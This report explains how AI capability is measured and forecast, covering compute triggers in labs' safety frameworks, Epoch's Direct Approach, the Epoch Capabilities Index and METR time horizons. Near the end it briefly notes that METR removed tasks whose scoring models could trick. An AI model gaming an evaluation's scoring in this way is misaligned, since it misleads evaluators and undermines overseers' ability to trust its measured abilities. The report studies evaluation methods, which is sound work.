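Three companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, all used multiples of effective compute in their first versions. The last column below shows how far the loss would have to fall to reach each multiple if α were 0.05 and the loss started 0.20 BPB above the floor.

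| Framework | Test again after an increase of | Fall in loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 0.007 BPB |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 0.013 BPB |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 0.017 BPB |

These differences are small. In Parameter Golf, scoring the same model with a sliding window lowered its BPB by 0.032, more than enough to set off all three triggers in the example. A company that calculates effective compute from loss therefore has to keep the test text, context length and scoring method fixed. It also needs a new reference curve if it changes the training data.

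In addition to using this multiple, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned new tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, which can add ability without much extra compute. OpenAI's framework also called for new tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Later versions moved away from compute. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 kept the factor of four but tied it to performance on automated tests in risky subjects, and it added a trigger for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 replaced its fixed multiple with regular tests of the company's most powerful models, and further tests for any model that seemed exceptionally capable. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also dropped its multiple, and covers every leading model the company plans to release, as well as smaller updates that bring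 an unexpectedly large gain in ability. None of these versions uses loss on general text as its trigger, and all of them use tests of the abilities themselves to determine whether a model has reached a dangerous level. The companies revise these documents often, so the current rules may differ.

One reason to prefer triggers tied to particular subjects is that a model's effective compute depends on the text used to measure its loss. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model had thousands of times less effective compute for medicine than for most other subjects. Conversely, extra training on a dangerous subject could raise a model's effective compute for that subject fourfold while barely changing the figure for general text.

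## Can loss be extrapolated to human-level AI, and what do forecasters use instead?

To extrapolate loss to human-level AI, forecasters must assume the lowest possible loss on human text and how close to it a model has to come. Nobody has measured either well. The most explicit attempt, from 2023, gives compute requirements that differ by many powers of ten across plausible assumptions. Many forecasters now use benchmark indices or the length of tasks AI systems can complete. These measures also work on closed and post-trained models, but none has a unit as well defined as the bit.

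### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much compute would be enough to train a model that can do the work of human experts. It bases the estimate on scaling laws for loss, whereas some earlier forecasts used comparisons with the human brain. Epoch AI, the research institute where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, calls this method the Direct Approach. Unlike two-step forecasts, it doesn't use benchmarks. It assumes that if a skilled judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert.

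Loss is relevant because it measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the two apart. A model's average loss on human text has two parts:

loss per token = entropy + excess

The entropy is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because writers have real choices about what comes next. The excess is the cost of the model's imperfect predictions, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

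excess = average of ln(true probability of the token / model's probability)

Suppose that a judge who knows both sets of probabilities reads a text and wants to know whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by the ratio in the formula above. If a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises by the excess per token, on average. The judge stops when the odds reach a chosen threshold, so

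tokens needed ≈ ln(threshold odds) / excess per token

With an excess of 0.01 nats per token and a threshold of 100 to 1, an ideal judge needs about 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens. (The full formula, which allows for occasional wrong verdicts, gives about 450.) Human judges overlook much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need a fixed multiple of the ideal judge's tokens, which they call the slowdown factor. A judge ten times slower would need about 4,600 tokens, a little less than the roughly 5,600 in a typical scientific paper.

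These horizons are not comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose that the model above averages 4.5 bytes per token, and that another makes exactly the same predictions with tokens of 6 bytes. The second model's excess per token is a third higher because each token covers more text, so its horizon is only 345 tokens. Both horizons cover about 2,070 bytes. The formula should therefore use bytes:

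bytes needed ≈ log2(threshold odds) / excess BPB

Both models have an excess of 0.0032 BPB, and 6.64 / 0.0032 gives the same 2,070 bytes.

Barnett and Besiroglu use chess to illustrate why play that is hard to distinguish from an expert's implies competence. If a grandmaster typically needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program must play at about grandmaster level, since nearly all games end sooner. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can play Go superbly in a style that no one would mistake for a person's. The method therefore estimates how much compute would be enough, though less might do.

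To convert a horizon to compute, they used the scaling law DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla model. Under that law, the excess is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore makes the horizon only 1.4 times as long, and a tenfold longer horizon takes about 3 million times the compute. The table below shows the compute needed for a judge who wants to be 90% sure, in operations, to the nearest power of ten. It uses this law with the central values that Epoch AI lists.

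| Text that must pass as human | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 53 times slower | 290 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 10^35 | 10^30 | 10^26 |
| 21,000 tokens | 10^39 | 10^34 | 10^29 |

The slowdown factors are roughly the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of Epoch's estimate, which came from a poll of its staff. One length is that of a typical scientific paper, and the other is the middle of Epoch's range for the horizon that matters. Ordinary differences of opinion about the slowdown and the length change the answer by 13 powers of ten.

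### From compute to a date

In 2023 Epoch combined this estimate with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress in an interactive model. The model gives the probability that, by a given year, training compute will be sufficient for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In mid-2023, the model's median year was 2036 with Epoch's default settings.

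The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compared this output with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 89 experts. Hadshar put the participants' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's model, and also looked up what they had said directly about transformative AI.

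| | Median year | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, Epoch's inputs | 2036 | 70% | 76% |
| Model, experts' inputs | 2052 | 49% | 65% |
| Model, superforecasters' inputs | 2065 | 38% | 53% |
| Experts' direct forecast | | | 16% |
| Superforecasters' direct forecast | | | 3.75% |

Spending growth is the biggest cause of the differences between the first three rows, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch expected the cost of the largest training runs to grow by 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. But neither factor explains why the superforecasters' direct forecast was 3.75% when the model gave 53%, because the model already used their figures for both. They must have doubted something else, such as whether this much compute would be enough. The definitions also differed. The survey counted AI as transformative only if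 world output rose at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year, and AI could change the world a great deal without causing that much growth.

Epoch has always said that the model's output is not its overall view, and that output has been unstable. In July 2023 Epoch reduced the compute requirements because the method gives an upper bound. It moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 operations became 10^30. In October it revised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress. The last published version has a median of 2029 and gives a 57% probability by 2030. Convergence Analysis, a research group, tested the model in 2024 and found that reasonable changes to the slowdown factor and the horizon made the median a few decades later. Replacing DeepMind's scaling law with a corrected fit by Epoch researchers made it earlier.

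### The entropy of text is unknown

The Direct Approach needs the excess of loss over entropy, but researchers can measure only the loss. They take the entropy to be the floor E of a fitted scaling law and subtract it from the loss. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* points out that nobody can estimate E without estimating the formula's other constants at the same time.

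The byte and token models of Marathe and colleagues show how large the error can be. On the same kind of held-out text, the fitted floor was 0.957 BPB for token models and 0.897 for byte models. A text has only one entropy, so the two floors can't both be right. If the true entropy is 0.897 or lower, even a token model with unlimited training would have an excess of at least 0.06 BPB, and an ideal judge would recognise it with odds of 100 to 1 within about 110 bytes, or one long sentence. The scaling law for token models would give that same model an infinite horizon, because it treats 0.957 as the entropy of the text.

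Forecasters could avoid the problem by testing judges on a series of models and extrapolating the length of text the judges need. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment that would suit this. Volunteers would see a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for being right as often as they claimed. Barnett and Besiroglu intended it to measure the slowdown factor, but it would also measure horizons directly. Forecasters would still have to assume that the trend continues far beyond the models tested.

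Sempere also doubts that people are just slower versions of an ideal judge. If they were, they could notice this and update faster. It seems more likely that people sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other, in which case reading more text helps less than the formula implies.

Loss can also understate how easily rare errors reveal a model, because it measures the evidence per token in text that a person wrote, while a judge may be reading text that the model wrote. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that it gives 1% of its probability at each step to a token no person would ever use there. This adds only 0.01 nats to its loss, so the formula gives a horizon of 460 tokens. In the model's own writing, however, an impossible token appears every 100 tokens on average, and a single one is enough to show that a model wrote the text. Barnett and Besiroglu give separate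 formulas for the two cases, but a scaling law for loss predicts only the value needed for human-written text.

### Imitation and usefulness

A more basic objection is that a model can be useful without imitating people. Much of the loss on human text comes from choices that don't affect quality, such as which of two synonyms a writer prefers. Barnett and Besiroglu accept this, which is why they call their result an upper bound. But an upper bound is of little use to a forecaster if the true requirement could be thousands of times lower.

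It could also be too low. DeepMind fitted its law to text from the internet, and a model might keep improving on ordinary web pages without getting better at research. Earlier comparisons showed that models with the same loss on general text can differ widely on specific tasks if their training data differs. A law fitted to scientific papers would be more relevant, although a paper leaves out most of the work that went into it.

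Models overtook people at predicting text years ago, so it can seem odd to look for human-level ability so much further down the loss curve. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested 60 people, who guessed the next token in passages from web pages and saw the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted, so some of it may have come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens.

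Comparing people's losses with models' is harder because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues instead showed 54 people two candidates, the real next token and one generated by GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be right. Each answer gives a ratio between two probabilities, and a person's probability for the real token can be calculated from these ratios. If a vocabulary had three tokens, and someone thought the real one was twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third, the real token's probability would be 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. The researchers sampled the alternatives instead of asking about all of them. People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough, since participants could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and some found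 the scoring confusing.

These results rule out using people's own loss as the threshold for human-level AI, because a small model passed it in 2021 and couldn't do a scientist's job. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have beaten people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. The Direct Approach avoids this problem because it compares the model with the text people write, not with how well they predict it. No reader could fully predict that text, because the writer knows where the argument is going.

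### The framework after 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which the Direct Approach leaves out. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable while making its text easier to distinguish from a human's, so an extrapolation of pretraining loss would miss the improvement.

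*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But training runs have probably not reached the compute that the Direct Approach would call for. Epoch put the largest run of 2023 at about 10^25 operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) cites a doubling of training compute about every six months and estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months. If both trends continued for three and a half years, the largest runs would now be equivalent to about 5 × 10^28 operations at 2023 efficiency. That is a twentieth of the 10^30 in the middle of the table's top row, and far below the 10^34 for the longer text.

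Models therefore seem to have become useful for work well before reaching perfect imitation. This is consistent with an upper bound, but it confirms that the bound was a poor guide to timing. The date forecasts made in 2023 can't be checked yet, since neither 2029 nor 2036 has come. The theory still explains what a small difference in loss means: with each reduction in excess BPB, it takes more text to tell a model's output from its training data.

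### Algorithmic progress measured by perplexity

Loss has a more modest use in forecasting, which is to measure how quickly training methods improve. Ho and colleagues collected perplexities for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, measured on WikiText and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly news text. They fitted a scaling law in which each passing year acts like an increase in model size and training data:

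loss = A / (N × e^(g·years))^α + B / (D × e^(h·years))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. In a hypothetical case where effective model size doubled every 14 months and effective data every 21, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, since 1/14 + 1/21 = 1/8.4. Ho and colleagues also estimate 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Over the nine years from 2014, this would amount to a factor of about 22,000, although no direct comparison in their data shows a gain that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period and contributed more to the fall in loss.

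Their data are per-token perplexities. To check whether differences between tokenizers had distorted the result, they added a term to the formula that depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With this term, the doubling time was 8.0 months, close to the original estimate. They suggest the estimate changed little because most models tested on a given dataset used similar vocabularies.

The check is reassuring but incomplete, because two tokenizers with equally large vocabularies can cut a text into very different numbers of tokens, as BPE and SuperBPE do. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching from whole words to parts of words lowered perplexity by about 30% with the same architecture. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by about 10%, so such a switch could be mistaken for more than three years of progress. Converting every score to BPB would remove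 the problem, but old papers often omit the token counts this requires.

Other changes matter just as much. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data cut perplexity on WikiText by nearly a third, from 8.27 to 5.59. The formula doesn't separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Longer contexts may also account for part of the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly effect of longer contexts is 10% to 60% as large as that of algorithmic progress. Their analysis covers only pretraining, so it excludes any gains from post-training since then.

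### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because loss misses post-training and closed models, forecasters need a scale built from benchmark scores. A single benchmark won't do, since it soon becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI uses the formula

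expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The program estimates all these values together from the table of scores.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a new one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the old one, which puts its capability at 120. Model Z was tested only on the new one and scores 50%, which puts its capability at 150. X and Z have no test in common, but a model like Y, which took both, links the two benchmarks. Y scored 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Those scores fit a capability of 140, and the program uses them to estimate how much harder the new benchmark is.

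A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better but stops separating them sooner as models improve.

The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Its zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch reports a 90% interval for every other model and leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90% after adjustment. It also publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, but the index belongs to Epoch.

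The ECI can rank closed chat models, which BPB can't, and it includes gains from post-training. When models score near the top of one benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one. But the index defines capability as high scores on the benchmarks people chose to build, so a developer can raise a model's index by training it on similar tasks. Using 41 benchmarks limits how much a developer gains by gaming one of them, but doesn't prevent gains from training for benchmarks in general. BPB on newly written text is harder to target in this way.

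ECI points are also less well defined than bits, because their spacing depends on the curve that the formula assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that curve makes going from 50% to 73% worth 10 points, and going from 73% to 88% worth another 10. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a critique of such scales, points out that other curves could fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. The models' order would hardly change, but estimates of how fast they are improving depend on the spacing. The ECI appears to have risen faster since 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived. According to the critique, benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and many test the mathematics and coding that reasoning models are best at. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the choice of tests.

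A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so one difficulty rating can't fit both groups. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each model on four abilities instead of one and adds human scores for comparison. This describes uneven skills better but is less convenient for extrapolating a single trend.

### Observational scaling laws

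The ECI makes no use of training compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto added it in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The laws are "observational" because the researchers trained nothing and worked with about 100 public models. They reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying capabilities, using the same statistical technique as Ren and colleagues' capability score. They then fitted two relationships:

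capability = a × log(compute) + b

score on a new task = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × capability + d)))

The constants a and b differ between model families because some developers get more from their compute than others. The constants c and d depend on the task and are the same for all families, so models from different developers can share one curve. If one family needs three times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, only the first relationship changes.

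With this method, Ruan and colleagues could predict several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly, as well as GPT-4's performance as an agent based on its scores on simpler tests. They could also predict how much models would gain from techniques such as writing out their reasoning.

The capability score has the same role as loss in a two-step forecast. Its advantage is that it already reflects differences in training data and post-training, which can make models with equal BPB get different benchmark scores. But it can't be more reliable than the benchmarks it is based on. As models approach full marks on those benchmarks, the capability score stops distinguishing them, whereas BPB would still show a difference. The capability score is also too coarse to compare two tokenizers or two small training runs.

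Forecasters still use the second relationship, as Pimpale and colleagues did with Elo ratings and release dates. The first is harder to apply to the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* says that the index's developers have much less information about compute for closed models, especially recent ones. Reasoning models also weaken the link with pretraining compute.

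### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that it completes half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software. A review of the original 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then fits a curve for each model:

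probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (log2 h − log2 t)))

where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and s sets how fast success falls off. With a horizon of two hours and an s of 0.6 (an invented value), a model would complete 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

The original study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed the estimates considerably:

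| Model | Original tasks, minutes | Revised tasks, minutes | Revised interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed. METR attributes most of the change in the estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Changing the software that runs the tests had a smaller effect.

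In November 2026 METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year.

A forecaster can extend this trend to any task length, but the predicted date depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of one 40-hour week in November 2026, a working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away. Models would reach it in mid-2028 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 at the older rate of seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence based on the recent pace, but predicts that this pace will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of compute spending.

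Time horizons have two large advantages over BPB. People outside the field can understand the unit, and the test measures what a finished agent can do with its tools. But the measurement is slow, expensive and imprecise. Of the 31 tasks in the January version that take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler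 couldn't test.

Equal multiples of task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

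The assumed shape of the curve can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks. According to the critique of capability scales, changing those failures to successes would lower its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The critique also warns against reading the horizon as an amount of capability. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had one of 293. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

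Saturation and gaming affect this measure as they do other benchmarks. METR wrote in January 2026 that the newest models could do all but relatively few of its tasks. It had also removed or repaired tasks whose scoring a model could trick. Adding longer tasks delays saturation, but they cost more to build and to time.

The November update also includes tasks that no program can score. In one test, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged whether the results were useful. Newsroom America reports that none were. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automated research would require this kind of judgement, because researchers have to choose what to investigate. Forecasters therefore can't infer from a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks how long a model can work usefully on tasks that need such judgement.
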